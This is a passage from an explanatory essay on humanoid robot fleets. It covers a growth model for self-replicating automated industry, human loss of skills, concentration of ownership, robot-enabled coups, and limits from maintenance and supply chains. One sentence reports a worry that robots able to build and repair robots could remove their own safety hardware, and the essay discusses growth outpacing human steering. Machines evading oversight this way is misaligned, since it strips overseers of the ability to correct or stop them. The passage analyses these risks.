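If robots could do all the work in mines, power plants and factories, they could build more robots, which could build still more. Output would no longer depend on the number of human workers. In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimated that fully automated industry, using today's physical technology and very capable AI, could copy itself about once a year.

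A simple model shows what that estimate depends on. The fleet's growth rate per year is

$$g = \frac{sH}{h} - \frac{1}{L}.$$

Each robot works $H$ hours a year and spends a share $s$ of them making robots. Building one robot takes $h$ hours of robot labour, including its materials, parts and share of the factory, and the robot lasts $L$ years. Suppose robots work 4,000 hours a year, spend half of them building robots and last four years. If a new robot takes 1,000 hours to build, the fleet's annual growth rate $g$ is 1.75 and the fleet doubles in about five months. At 2,100 hours per robot, the fleet doubles in about a year, close to Hadshar and Davidson's estimate. Above 8,000 hours, the fleet shrinks because robots wear out faster than they can replace themselves.

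Nobody knows $h$ for a complete supply chain, and the model assumes that robots can do every step. If people still had to do 50 hours of work per robot, building 100 million robots a year would take 2.5 million full-time workers. The need for land, ore, energy and permits would also slow growth. Today robots do some of the work in factories that make robots, but people still supply the parts and repair the machines.

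Alt and colleagues worry that such growth could happen too fast for people to steer, and that robots able to build and repair robots could also remove their own safety hardware. Growth could be too fast even if the robots were not hostile. Competing companies and governments might expand their fleets as fast as possible because any that paused would fall behind.

### Losing the skills to do without them

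Alt and colleagues also describe a slower kind of dependence. Once machines do most of the work at a site, its owners redesign it around them, as has already happened in some warehouses and ports. People stop practising the work and eventually cannot do it, or even supervise it properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators get control back in an emergency, when the task is hardest and they are out of practice.

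The essay compares this with cities built around cars, which planners now struggle to change. Humanoids may be less of a problem in this respect, because their makers want them to use the same stairs, shelves and tools as people, so a person could take over if a robot broke down. However, there might not be enough people who knew how to do the job. A hospital could reduce that risk by having staff regularly do some of the robots' work, although it would have to pay for labour it does not normally need.

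### Who controls the fleets

Robots could also shift power towards their owners. A large fleet needs factories, spare parts and service centres, so Alt and colleagues expect a few very large companies to own most robots and keep most of the gains. Perlo and colleagues add that employers who need fewer workers have less reason to respond to workers' demands, and that customers could come to depend on the fleet owners for goods and services.

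Cheap robots could keep ownership from becoming concentrated. Unitree's R1 starts at $4,900, and if prices stay low and many companies compete, small businesses and households could own robots too. But owners won't fully control a robot that depends on its manufacturer's servers and updates, because the manufacturer can change what it does or stop supporting it. Supply is already concentrated in one country. China holds an estimated 85% of the humanoid market, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), although many companies share it.

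The most serious version of the argument concerns coups. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Alt and colleagues argue that if robots did these jobs, the leader might need only a few people at the top to agree. No country has such a robot army, and current robots need many people to charge, repair and direct them. A government that automates its forces could keep some of the protection that refusal provides by dividing control of the robots between institutions, but it would have to do so before robots replaced the people who can refuse orders.

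### Which limits are falling

The industrial explosion and a robot-backed coup would both require robots far more capable than today's, but a fleet-wide fault can occur in simple machines. The vacuum incident involved nearly 7,000 of them, about the number of humanoids sold for industrial and professional service use in 2025.

Limits on production are easing fastest, judging by China's output, though it is unclear how many of the new humanoids do useful work. Reliability is also improving, according to Google DeepMind's own tests, but robots with the error rate of the Mercedes-Benz pilot would still need someone to fix their mistakes throughout a shift.

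Batteries still limit how long a robot can work without a break. But a site with spare batteries and enough chargers can keep robots working almost continuously by swapping batteries quickly, as in the half marathon. The robots don't need to carry more energy for this.

Maintenance may be harder to scale. The 96-robot fleet described earlier had about one fault per 35 robot-hours. At that rate, 100,000 working robots would have about 2,800 faults an hour. Restarting the software can clear many of them, but a worn gear has to be replaced. If one fault in 20 needed an hour of a technician's time, the fleet would need about 140 technicians working at any moment. That is a small number for a fleet this size, so repairs would not stop a large company from running one unless hardware faults were much more common.

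Supply chains are getting harder to manage for companies outside China. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a humanoid's set of actuators cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. Avoiding Chinese actuators would add $3.6 billion to the cost of 100,000 robots. The FCC does not ban imported actuators, but to count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65% of its component costs, rising to 75% in 2029. A manufacturer that uses Chinese actuators to save money may therefore need special approval from the Department of War to sell a new model in the United States.
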